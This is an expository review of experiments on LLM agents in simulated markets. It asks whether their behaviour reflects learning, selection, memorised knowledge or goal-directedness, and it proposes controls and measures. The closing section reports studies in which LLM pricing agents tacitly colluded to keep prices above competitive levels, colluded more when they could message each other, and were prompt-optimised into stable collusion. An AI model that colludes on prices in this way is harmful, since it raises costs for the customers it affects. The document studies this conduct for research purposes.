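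Pilgrim and colleagues present the experiment as a deliberately simple demonstration. They tested one model on one kind of problem, after using a pilot to adjust the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds. The agents never traded or communicated, so the design resembles an evolutionary search algorithm with an economic scoring rule. The two markets also differed in two ways at once, since one fined errors and the other charged for tokens. The results show that selection can change a population of LLM agents quickly, but they don't show how much selection occurs in an ordinary simulated economy.

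### Agents that know how selection works

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which selection and individual reasoning were harder to separate. Twelve agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. In each round, half the agents could give away some of their resources, and the recipient got double the amount given. Donors could see how recipients had recently treated others. The six agents with the most resources survived to the next generation, and six new agents joined them. The experiment ran for ten generations.

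The agents knew these rules, including that only the best half would survive. Each new agent also read the survivors' strategies and final scores before writing its own strategy, so it learned from other agents' experience, but only at that point. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no opportunity to learn this way.

The study used models that are now old. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of five runs. Those two runs began with average donations of 44% and 47%, while the three successful runs began between 50% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may fail below some threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish one.

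They compared the generosity of survivors with that of agents that didn't survive, which is close to measuring selection with the Price equation. If the survivors donate a fraction S on average and the others donate N, the average for everyone is (S + N)/2. Keeping only the survivors therefore raises it by

S − (S + N)/2 = (S − N)/2

In the best Claude run, selection favoured generous agents in 6 of 10 generations. Vallinder and Hughes call the effect quite weak. If survival had nothing to do with generosity, a count of 6 or more would still occur 38% of the time.

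New agents were often more generous than the survivors in the Claude run and less generous in the GPT-4o run. Much of the change may therefore have come from how each model writes a new strategy. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this bias and propose testing new agents against a fixed background population.

The design has no neutral condition, but adding one would be easy. The program would choose survivors at random while still describing them to new agents as the best performers. If donations rose just as much, selection didn't cause the rise. A further test would shuffle the scores attached to the survivors' strategies. If new agents then wrote equally generous strategies, they weren't learning from which strategies had succeeded.

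Selection can also favor agents for reasons unrelated to their strategy. In the donor game, agents that receive in the last round tend to finish richer than those that give. Vallinder and Hughes therefore ran each generation's game twice, so that every agent received in the last round once, and averaged the two scores.

### Selecting agents by wealth

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) use bankruptcy and copying to build better problem-solving systems. Their agents share one frozen model, and each has its own prompt and a fixed bid. At every step of a task, the agents whose prompts apply compete in an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. An agent receives any task reward that arrives while it is acting, and it can also earn money by leaving the task in a state that the next agent will pay to take over.

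Selection can make prices more accurate in this system even though no agent ever changes its bid. A chart of winning bids would look as if the agents were learning what their work was worth. Suppose acting at some point in a task is worth 10 units. An agent that bids 12 loses 2 each time it wins and eventually goes bankrupt. An agent that bids 6 earns 4 each time, so it grows rich and the program copies it with variations. A new agent's bid is set slightly above the highest competing bid, so the newcomer takes over the work at just over 6. The winning bid rises this way until it is close to 10. Qi and colleagues prove a version of this result, assuming that the situation keeps recurring, payoffs are stable, and good new agents keep arriving.

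However, the population's prompts don't vary blindly, because the program amends the prompts of failed agents to correct what went wrong. It makes only small changes to the prompts of rich agents. An agent has learned only if we regard the amended agent as the old one with better instructions, rather than as a new agent. Either way, the improvement belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term.

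On a set of mathematics problems, a population based on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.9% before training and an average of 43.9% after. This is a large improvement, but still below the 51.9% of a single agent without the population's restrictions. The best run reached 57.0%, but reporting the best run is a kind of survivorship bias, since the luckiest of several runs will usually beat the average even if they are all equally good.

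Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system on a set of financial research tasks:

| Version | Average score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No amended versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single agent with all the tools | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the amended agents caused the largest drop, which suggests that correcting failures mattered at least as much as copying success. But it also cut off a supply of new agents, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the corrections alone.

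None of these versions keeps the rewriting while making survival random. The two effects could be separated by testing four versions of the system, which combine survival based on either wealth or chance with new prompts that either correct past failures or change without regard to them. If corrections raised scores even when survival was random, the gain would come from using past failures to write better instructions. If survival based on wealth raised scores even when prompts changed without regard to past failures, selection would be enough to produce a gain.

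## Did the agents learn the answer or already know it?

Pilgrim and colleagues' population became more accurate at arithmetic, but its prompts only drew out a skill that the model already had. The same problem arises with a single agent, because a language model starts a simulation with whatever it learned from its training text. Agents can therefore seem to have learned something from a market when it only led them to use what they already knew.

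Training text can supply several answers to the same problem. In the forecasting market, the textbook valuation formula gives 60. Published accounts of the original human experiment describe prices that rose close to 1,000 and then crashed. In ordinary financial writing, people often assume that a rising price will keep rising. A model could therefore forecast 60, help inflate a bubble or follow the trend, all without learning anything from the market it was in.

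Saxena and colleagues measured one of these tendencies outside the market. They showed each of their 15 models the same made-up history, in which the price rose from 53.65 to 67.47 over six periods, and asked for a forecast for period 8. Continuing the last price change would give 75.4. Since every model saw the same history, the differences between their forecasts came from the models. The models that formed large bubbles in the full experiment were mostly those that gave high forecasts here and had middling scores on tests of mathematics and science.

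### What a prompt gives away

Instructions can also contain the answer. The forecasting instructions state the mean dividend and the interest rate, and the obvious way to use them is to divide the first by the second to value the share. A model would have much less reason to do this if the instructions called them "quantity A" and "percentage B". The hint that early prices will probably lie between 0 and 100 also helps, because an agent that picks the midpoint starts only 10 away from the fundamental price.

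A stated objective can have the same effect. Suppose sellers change their prices after losses, but their prompt includes an instruction to learn from losses and adjust prices. They are learning from experience, but they didn't discover that they should respond to losses, so the result mostly shows that the model follows instructions. The instruction to look for curved trends, which brought bubbles back to Qwen3-14B's markets, is a similar case.

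A quick check is to give the prompt to a fresh copy of the model, with no history, and ask what a sensible participant would end up doing. If the answer matches the agents' behaviour at the end of the simulation, learning isn't needed to explain it.

### Two learning curves with the same final score

Suppose two agents play a game for five rounds and can score up to 100 points in each:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
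|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 91 | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Agent B | 30 | 55 | 72 | 84 | 90 |

A and B have the same final score, although B improved by 60 points and A didn't improve at all. Averaging over all five rounds is even more misleading, because A then leads by 90 to 66 even though only B could have learned.

A's flat line doesn't show that it can't learn. It had only 10 points left to gain, while B had 70. One way to allow for this is to divide the improvement by the room available:

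share of possible improvement = (last score − first score) / (maximum score − first score)

This gives B 86% and A zero. But the measure is unreliable for agents that start near 100. An agent that goes from 98 to 99 gets 50% for a single point that could easily be luck. For an agent that starts at 100, as Gemini-3-Flash did when it played only with copies of itself, the formula is zero divided by zero.

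B's rising curve isn't conclusive either, because B might have recognised a textbook game partway through. To rule this out, the researcher needs a game in which the textbook answer is wrong, or one whose answer isn't in any textbook.

### What the models knew about the forecasting market

Saxena and colleagues looked for data leakage, in which a model acts on knowledge of the experiment memorised in training. They first searched the agents' written justifications for about 30 telltale words and phrases, such as the original researchers' names, "learning-to-forecast" and "previous experiments". Only two models used any of them. Gemini-3-Flash mentioned "previous results" and "Rational Expectations" fewer than 11 times each in 1,800 justifications. OpenAI's o3 used seven of the terms, mostly once or twice each, but wrote "laboratory" 311 times. It used that word while working out how to maximise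 its earnings, not while trying to copy human behaviour.

They then showed each model the experiment's instructions and asked three questions, five times each:

- Which experiment are these instructions most likely to come from?
- What was its main result?
- Given that price bubbles form in this experiment, roughly how high do they go?

Four models (o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) named the paper and its authors. Those four and Gemini-2.5-Flash described the main finding, though not every time. No model gave the bubbles' actual peak, which was near 1,000, and most answers were between 100 and 300. The other ten models showed no sign of leakage.

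Saxena and colleagues conclude that leakage doesn't drive the models' core behaviour, since none of the models reproduced the human results exactly and most behaved very differently. That is a good argument that the models weren't imitating the human results, but it doesn't rule out a model applying theory it already knew. An agent can divide 3 by 0.05 without having heard of the experiment or writing any of the words in the search.

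The three models that stayed at or very near 60 were all among the five that showed leakage. If leakage and staying near 60 were unrelated, this would happen about 2% of the time (10 in 455). Leakage may not be the cause, because stronger models tend both to remember more papers and to value shares correctly. But the overlap makes it hard to conclude that these models worked out their forecasts of 60 from the market.

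The o3 results raise the opposite concern, because o3 recognised the paper and also formed a bubble in every run, as it might if it were imitating the human participants. Saxena and colleagues therefore warn against using o3 as a stand-in for people. They have more confidence in Qwen3-14B, which came closest to the human results and showed no sign of having seen them in training.

Prior knowledge can also make learning easier. An agent that knows the price equation, as Gemini-3-Flash apparently did, can work backwards from a price to the forecasts behind it. A price of 80, for example, implies an average forecast of 1.05 × 80 − 3 = 81. If the agent forecast 60 and knows that there are six participants, it can work out that the other five averaged 85.2. It learns this about its opponents from experience, but only because it already knew the equation. Saxena and colleagues compare this prior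 knowledge to a human trader's past experience and describe it as an informational advantage over the Qwen agents.

Their search and questions show what the models could recall, but not whether recalling it changed any forecast. A model may recognise a paper when asked about it without recalling it while forecasting. A researcher has to alter the market to test whether recall affects the forecasts.

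### Changing the market so that a remembered answer fails

Different changes reveal different kinds of prior knowledge. The table shows how five would affect the forecasting market. "Correct forecast" means the constant forecast that would earn full points if all six agents made it.

| Change | Correct forecast | Agent that remembers "60" | Agent that remembers "dividend ÷ interest rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
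| Neutral words replace "share" and "dividend" | 60 | Right, if it recognises the experiment | Right, if it sees that the formula applies |
| All amounts of money are ten times larger | 600 | Wrong | Right |
| The stated interest rate is 4%, not 5% | 75 | Wrong | Right |
| The program secretly uses a dividend of 2, not 3 | 40 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The program secretly gives full points for a forecast 10 above the price | 270 | Wrong | Wrong |

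If performance drops when only the wording changes, the agents were relying on the original wording. It may have cued a memorised answer, but it may also have helped them understand the task, so a drop doesn't prove memorisation. Changing the units and stated parameters exposes a memorised number, but an agent that knows the formula can calculate the new answer without learning from the market. Only changes that agents aren't told about require them to use their results.

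A hidden change must also make the old answer earn noticeably fewer points. With a secret dividend of 2, six agents that all forecast 60 would produce a price of 59.05. Each forecast would be off by less than 1, and each agent would still earn about 1,276 of the 1,300 points, so the agents would have almost no reason to change their forecasts.

The secret scoring rule in the last row is a much better test, provided the researcher also removes the points table from the instructions. Six agents forecasting 60 would now earn nothing, because the price would be 60 and the rule rewards a forecast of 70. If one of them tried 70, the price would rise to 61.6 and that agent would earn about 1,233 points. That is a large reward for trying something new that no finance textbook would suggest.

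The same approach works in a double auction. In Struski and colleagues' market, a model that recognised Smith's design might have aimed for the equilibrium price of $2.00. Adding 37 cents to every reservation price would move the equilibrium to $2.37 without changing the potential gains from trade.

### Tasks whose answer nobody could know in advance

A researcher can also generate a new problem for every run and hide part of it. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) includes three business tasks built this way. Each task lasts 100 periods. In each period, the agent takes one action and then gets feedback.

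In the procurement task, the agent has a budget and a list of offers, such as $2 for two units of product A and three of product B. It submits a purchase plan and learns how good the plan was, according to a simple formula that it never sees. In the scheduling task, it assigns workers to tasks. The workers' preferences and the tasks' requirements are hidden, but after each attempt the agent learns of one or more problems with the assignment. In the pricing task, it sets prices for several products and sees the quantity sold and the profit on each. Demand changes in a predictable pattern, which the agent has to work out so that it can adjust its prices in advance.

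Every period is a new chat session with the same opening instructions, so the agent can carry information forward only by looking up its earlier attempts or reading notes it wrote to itself. A researcher could easily remove this memory by withholding the lookup and note-taking tools, then run the same problems again.

Fish and colleagues used three levels of difficulty, Basic, Medium and Hard, and can create harder ones by enlarging the problem. For example, if each worker takes one task, there are 120 ways to assign five workers to five tasks and about 3.6 million ways to assign ten workers to ten tasks. An agent with 100 attempts could try most of the assignments in the small problem but almost none in the large one. Researchers can also make the tasks harder when a model gets close to a perfect score, which leaves room to measure further improvement.

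In procurement and scheduling, the best answer stays the same, so the score depends on the agent's best or final action, and finding the best answer once is enough for full marks. In pricing, the best answer keeps changing. The agent gets an initial period to explore, and its score then depends on how good its prices are in each period.

These scores come closer to measuring learning than a final score in an ordinary market does, because no agent could reliably give a perfect answer in the first period. But a score based on the best of 100 attempts can also come from luck. If random plans were equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of 100 would average 0.99 without any learning. Good plans are presumably much rarer in the real tasks, but comparing the agents with a random searcher would show how much of a score is due to repeated guessing. A high pricing score is harder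 to get by luck, because one lucky price has little effect on it.

Fish and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o on 12 problems at each difficulty level of each task. All three were reasonably competent at the Basic level, to varying degrees. At the Medium and Hard levels, none came close to the maximum score and some scored near the minimum. These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

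A comparison with ordinary exams will stay useful for longer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-4o scored 85.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.9%. On 1,000 questions about economic reasoning, all three models scored between 80% and 82%. Yet their scores differed clearly on most of the tests in *EconEvals*. Models with similar knowledge of economics can therefore perform quite differently in an unfamiliar environment. Part of that difference may still come from prior skill, because a model that already knows good search methods will make better use of the same feedback.

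### From one agent to a population

In the three *EconEvals* tasks, only one agent is learning. The hidden formula stays fixed or changes in a set pattern whatever the agent does, so a correct lesson stays useful. In a population, other agents may learn the same lesson at the same time.

Suppose ten sellers choose each day between two streets, and each street has ten customers. On Monday eight sellers choose North Street and get 1.25 customers each, while the two on South Street get five each. Any single seller on North Street would do better by moving. But if all eight are copies of one model, they may all move, and on Tuesday all ten sellers will be on South Street with one customer each. Every seller would then be worse off, even though the eight that moved had learned from accurate evidence. A test of one seller at a time would have given the model a high score for learning.

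Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that harmless quirks in individual agents may add up to unwanted results for the whole system. It reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. A single-agent benchmark can't measure this because it has no peers.

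### Skills and inclinations that agents bring to a market

Models enter a simulation with tendencies as well as knowledge. Fish and colleagues measured some of these tendencies with "litmus tests," which have no correct answer. One test asks an agent to assign work with both total output and equal treatment in mind. GPT-4o gave more weight to equality than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Each model could pursue either aim effectively when told to pursue only that one, so the difference seems to reflect inclination rather than ability. Two other tests measured patience and, in a market with several LLM sellers, collusion. The more patient models tended to collude more, but a comparison of three models is only weak evidence of a link.

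Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) examines how much these differences matter compared with instructions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Claude agents then bargained with each other over the books. The employees also ranked ten books themselves. When pairs of these books were compared, an agent's ranking matched its owner's 61% of the time, against the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly.

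It then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, a French news report, puts the number of participants at 201. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone left with a book. In its figures, ruthless agents scored 0.02 points higher than cooperative agents, while agents running on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, scored 0.12 higher than those on the smaller Haiku. The scores were based on Claude's estimate of what each person wanted, so they measure bargaining and not whether people liked their books.

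The model's effect was six times as large as that of the instructions, but that ratio depends on which instructions Anthropic compared. An instruction to accept the first offer would probably have made a bigger difference. The instructions did affect the agents' behavior. According to Clubic, the cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often.

The stronger model may have an advantage before any trading begins. An earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal*, ran four versions of a small market for employees' belongings, two with only Opus agents and two with both Opus and Haiku agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that, across 161 items sold in at least two versions, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12.

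One of these items, a lab-grown ruby, sold for $65 through an Opus agent and $35 through a Haiku agent. Opus had opened at $60 and Haiku at $40, so $20 of the $30 gap was already present in the opening prices. Sellers whose owners asked for aggressive tactics also got higher prices, but The Decoder attributes this entirely to their higher opening prices. Owners chose these instructions themselves, so this comparison is weaker than the one in Project Swap, where Anthropic varied the instructions.

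A fixed advantage of this kind can look like learning in a longer simulation. If Opus agents gain $2 more than Haiku agents on every trade, they will be $2 ahead after one trade and $40 ahead after twenty. A chart of wealth would show the gap widening, as it would if only the Opus agents were learning. The gap in profit per trade is a better measure, because it would stay at $2 if the advantage came from the model alone and would grow if the Opus agents were learning faster than the Haiku agents.

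## When is adaptation directed at a goal?

A seller that reads its past results and raises its price because of them has learned from experience, but that doesn't show that it raised the price in order to earn more. To decide whether an agent's behavior is directed at a goal, researchers mostly rely on two criteria developed for artificial agents in general. One is how well a goal predicts what the agent does. The other is whether the agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

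### Can a goal predict the agent's choices?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They pick a candidate goal, model an agent that pursues it more or less reliably, and measure how much better the model predicts the real choices than random guessing does. For a single choice, the model gives each option a probability proportional to

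exp(β × expected payoff)

where β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Using the β that fits the real choices best, they calculate

goal-directedness = average of log(probability the model gave the actual choice) − log(1 / number of options)

In their example, a mouse sees whether some cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also predicts 80%, so the first term is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50 with natural logarithms. Random guessing gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

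The same formula works for a seller. Suppose a low price sells ten units for a profit of $5, a high price sells four units for a profit of $6, and the seller picks the high price in 90% of rounds. The seller's score for the goal of profit is 0.37. Its score for the goal of selling as many units as possible is also 0.37, because consistently avoiding a goal gets the same score as consistently pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would correct this by giving −0.37 for units sold.

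The measure gives less credit for goals that are easy to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area in a small grid world from one square to four, the best route's score for reaching the target fell, because more routes would now have succeeded. High market efficiency is likewise weak evidence of what traders were aiming for, because even random traders achieve it.

The score also depends on which goals the researcher considers. An agent that always does the same thing gets a perfect score for the goal of doing that thing, because the goal predicts its behaviour perfectly. A seller that always charges $2 therefore gets a perfect score for the goal of charging $2, and also for the goal of maximising profit as long as $2 is the most profitable price. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers behaviour only in the conditions observed, and suggest that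 changing those conditions could separate true goals from those that only fit the observed behaviour.

### Would the agent adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

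They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

and going left finds it 30% of the time. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, a mouse that wants cheese should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice now carries the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time. If both things change, right is best again. A mouse that simply heads for the likelier side would pass the first test and fail the other two, so one change is often not enough to identify a goal.

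Changing the exchange's rules could help explain why LLM agents in Struski and colleagues' double auction usually improved offers by one cent. Suppose the exchange accepted every ask and chose among the affordable ones by lottery, and the prompt explained the new rule. Undercutting by a cent would no longer help a seller get the trade. Sellers that had undercut to get trades should stop, while those that did it out of habit would continue.

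Whether we find an agent depends on which system we test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent under this definition. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They draw a similar distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to the consequences of actions but the fixed policy it produces generally does not.

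An LLM agent's weights are also fixed, but an experimenter can tell it in the prompt that its actions now have different effects. The definition requires the agent to be aware of the change, either from a description or from repeated trials. If the change is described, the test measures only goal-direction. If the agent has to discover the change from the results of its actions, the test also requires learning, and the agent could fail because it didn't learn about the change or because its behavior isn't goal-directed.

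The definition also clarifies what could have adapted in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market. A new payment rule would have changed which prompts survived but not how any agent behaved, so if anything adapted to the payment rule, it was the selection process, not the agents.

### Changing the reward and withholding the results

Psychologists distinguish goals from habits with a test called outcome devaluation. In a well-known version, published by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then took the lever away and made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets, so that those rats came to dislike them. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced nothing, and the rats that disliked the pellets pressed less. They must have connected pressing with the pellets, because they had never pressed the lever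 and received a pellet they disliked. In later work, Adams found that rats with much longer training kept pressing, as if from habit.

The final stage has no pellets because otherwise a rat could press the lever from habit, get an unpleasant pellet, and gradually learn to stop. Without pellets, any immediate difference in pressing has to come from what the rat already knew about the lever combined with the pellets' new value.

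A market test could work the same way. Suppose a seller can open in the morning or the evening. One time brings ten customers and a profit of $3, and the other brings four customers and a profit of $6. The program assigns these outcomes to the two times at random, so textbook knowledge doesn't help. For 30 rounds the seller earns a share of its profit, and in this run it learns to open in the evening, when profits are higher. The program then announces that pay will depend on the number of customers served, and that the seller will see no further results until after the experiment.

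| | Pay still depends on profit | Pay now depends on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed seller with its record | Evening | Morning |
| Seller with a habit | Evening | Evening |
| Goal-directed seller without its record | No basis for choosing | No basis for choosing |

Only the first seller should switch to the morning in the next round. If sellers without a record switch too, the announcement itself may be pointing them to the morning. The program should also explain why the results are missing, because an agent might otherwise read a blank entry as a day without customers.

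In the notation a = f(g, x, h), this test changes the goal g and keeps the present conditions x and the record h as similar as possible. Passing it shows that the seller can use its experience to serve a new goal. But the seller's original move to the evening could still have been a habit that it reconsidered only when the announcement arrived. To test the original move, some sellers should be paid per customer from round 1. If they also settle on the evening, the payment rule wasn't guiding what they learned.

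Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a seller might react to an announcement about pay more readily than to any other change in what its choices are worth. A version closer to the rat experiment would keep the payment rule unchanged. The prompt could mention that evening customers pay with vouchers and that the bank has just stopped accepting them. A seller pursuing profit should infer that evening sales are no longer worthwhile.

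### How goal-directed are language models?

An agent may fail such a test because it can't work out what to do, not because it has no goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare each model with its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score if it fully used its abilities − random score)

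If a seller earns $22 where random choices would earn $10 and its abilities would allow $30, its goal-directedness is (22 − 10)/(30 − 10), or 0.6. A weak seller that does its best scores 1, even though it can earn less than a strong seller that scores below 1.

Everitt and colleagues estimate ability by testing each part of a task separately. In one task, a model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had an error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging nine measurements of a 10 cm block reduces the typical error from about 1 cm to about a third of that. In a separate test, the same model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate the towers it could have built if it had taken the same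 care in the full task.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it measured each block only once and built a worse tower as a result. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

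These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but the method is still useful. In a simulated market, a researcher could show a copy of the seller a recorded history and ask which price would have earned the most. If the copy answers correctly but the seller keeps charging a different price, lack of ability doesn't explain the seller's choice.

A low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and developers may also train models to keep replies short or finish quickly. Persistence is ambiguous too. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, and a researcher who only counted measurements could mistake this for dedication.

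In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that a good overall score might hide. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

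Judged by its success rate, the model in the maze without a door was almost perfectly goal-directed, but it was also drawn to the useless key, perhaps because keys are worth having in many of the stories and games in its training text. A trading agent could similarly be drawn to actions that don't serve its goal, such as beating a standing offer even when this brings no benefit.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs called probes to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze with the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This kind of evidence can distinguish an agent that isn't seeking the goal from one that is mistaken about where the goal is. It isn't conclusive, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A stronger test would be to alter the internal map and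 check whether the model's moves change.

All of these measures are hard to apply in markets. According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact. "Maximise profit" is vague because it doesn't specify a period. A seller that undercuts its rival may be trying to maximise profit today, while one that keeps its price high may be trying to maximise it over the whole run.

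### Are an agent's stated reasons evidence?

Language models can write down reasons for their actions, but those reasons may not reveal their goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model in Struski and colleagues' auction whose reasoning was available. The researchers compared what its agents wrote before slightly improving an offer with what they wrote before accepting an offer from the other side.

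For each word, they calculated a log-odds ratio, which measures how much more common the word is in one set of texts than in the other. If "secure" made up 6 in 1,000 words before acceptances and 2 in 1,000 before small improvements, its odds ratio would be about 3 and its log-odds ratio about 1.1. They weighted the ratios so that rare words couldn't reach the top of the list by chance. Words of urgency and completion, such as "waiting", "secure" and "lock", were more common before acceptances. Words about strategy and gain, such as "position", "room" and "maximize", were more common before small improvements.

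Struski and colleagues interpret this as agents pursuing profit first and later trying to secure a trade. They call the evidence suggestive because the analysis shows which words distinguish the two kinds of move, but not what causes an agent to switch, and because written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind a decision. A simpler reading is that an agent about to accept an offer will tend to write about securing a trade, whatever led it to accept.

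Saxena and colleagues instead had every agent in their forecasting market write a justification before giving its forecast. Because a language model produces text in order, the justification could influence the forecast rather than just rationalize it afterwards. It may still have left out whatever affected the forecast most. Saxena and colleagues are cautious about their most striking example, writing that Gemini-3-Flash "appears" to reason about other participants' forecasts and that the justifications suggest why it earned more than GPT-5 Mini.

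Saxena and colleagues make better use of agents' stated reasons when they study price bubbles. Bubbles tended to form in runs where few agents mentioned the fundamental price and many described extrapolating along a curve. This correlation suggested a possible cause. The researchers then told agents to look for curved trends, and bubbles returned to a market where they had disappeared, which is evidence that this kind of extrapolation helps cause bubbles.

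Similar experiments could test whether a single agent's stated reason affects its decision. Suppose Gemini-3-Flash writes that the others will forecast 90 and forecasts 88 itself. The researcher can change 90 to 70 in the text, let the model continue from there, and see whether its forecast falls. If it still forecasts 88, the stated reason didn't affect the forecast. If the forecast falls, this shows only that the model uses what it has written, since it might have arrived at the original 90 for reasons it never mentioned.

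### Measuring collusion

Claims about goals in LLM markets matter most in practice when they concern price collusion. Sellers collude when they keep prices high by making undercutting unprofitable for each other, and the collusion is tacit if they do so without an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces the research to automated pricing in early online commerce. It notes that even Q-learning programs, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth, can reach prices above the competitive level without communicating.

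Here is a small market that shows how economists measure this. Two sellers each charge $4, $5 or $6 and have no costs. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 12 − 2p + q units, which gives these profits per period:

| | Rival charges $4 | Rival charges $5 | Rival charges $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $4 | $32 | $36 | $40 |
| Seller charges $5 | $30 | $35 | $40 |
| Seller charges $6 | $24 | $30 | $36 |

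If both charge $4, neither can gain by changing its own price, so $32 is the competitive profit in this kind of market. A single owner of both shops would charge $6 in each and earn $36 from each, which is the monopoly profit. The usual profit index places the observed profit π between the two:

profit index = (π − π_competitive) / (π_monopoly − π_competitive)

The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. When both sellers charge $5, each earns $35, and the index is (35 − 32) / (36 − 32), or 0.75. That price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, so an index based on profit can look more alarming than one based on price.

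We can't tell from the index why profits are high. If both sellers pick from the three prices at random, each earns $33.67 on average and the index is 0.42. These sellers have no goal, no memory and no influence on each other's choices. They score well above zero only because every available price is at or above the competitive price.

### What the collusion studies found

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 sellers set prices repeatedly. The sellers could see past prices and their own profits and write notes for later periods, but they couldn't communicate with each other. They soon reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. The paper reports signs that the sellers' concern about price wars contributed to this.

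One study compared two versions of the sellers' instructions, both of which gave long-run profit as the top priority. Prices were lower with the version that included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. If the goal alone had determined the prices, this reminder shouldn't have mattered, because the sellers could have learned the same thing from their results. This suggests that the models were responding partly to what the prompt emphasized.

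Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, found that LLM sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Collusion also varied between models and with pressures such as oversight. According to Struski and colleagues, the study counts high prices and repeated one-cent price cuts in a stalled market as signs of collusion. The effect of messages is more persuasive than either sign alone, because the auction's rules are the same with and without messages. Messages could still raise prices by giving every seller the same number to start from.

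In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, a separate procedure rewrote two sellers' shared guidance over three rounds to increase profit (Tian, 2026). Sellers without the guidance already charged more than the competitive price. The procedure mainly made the sellers' behaviour more stable, and they stayed collusive in test markets with different settings. Tian concludes that the agents learned more stable strategies for tacit collusion.

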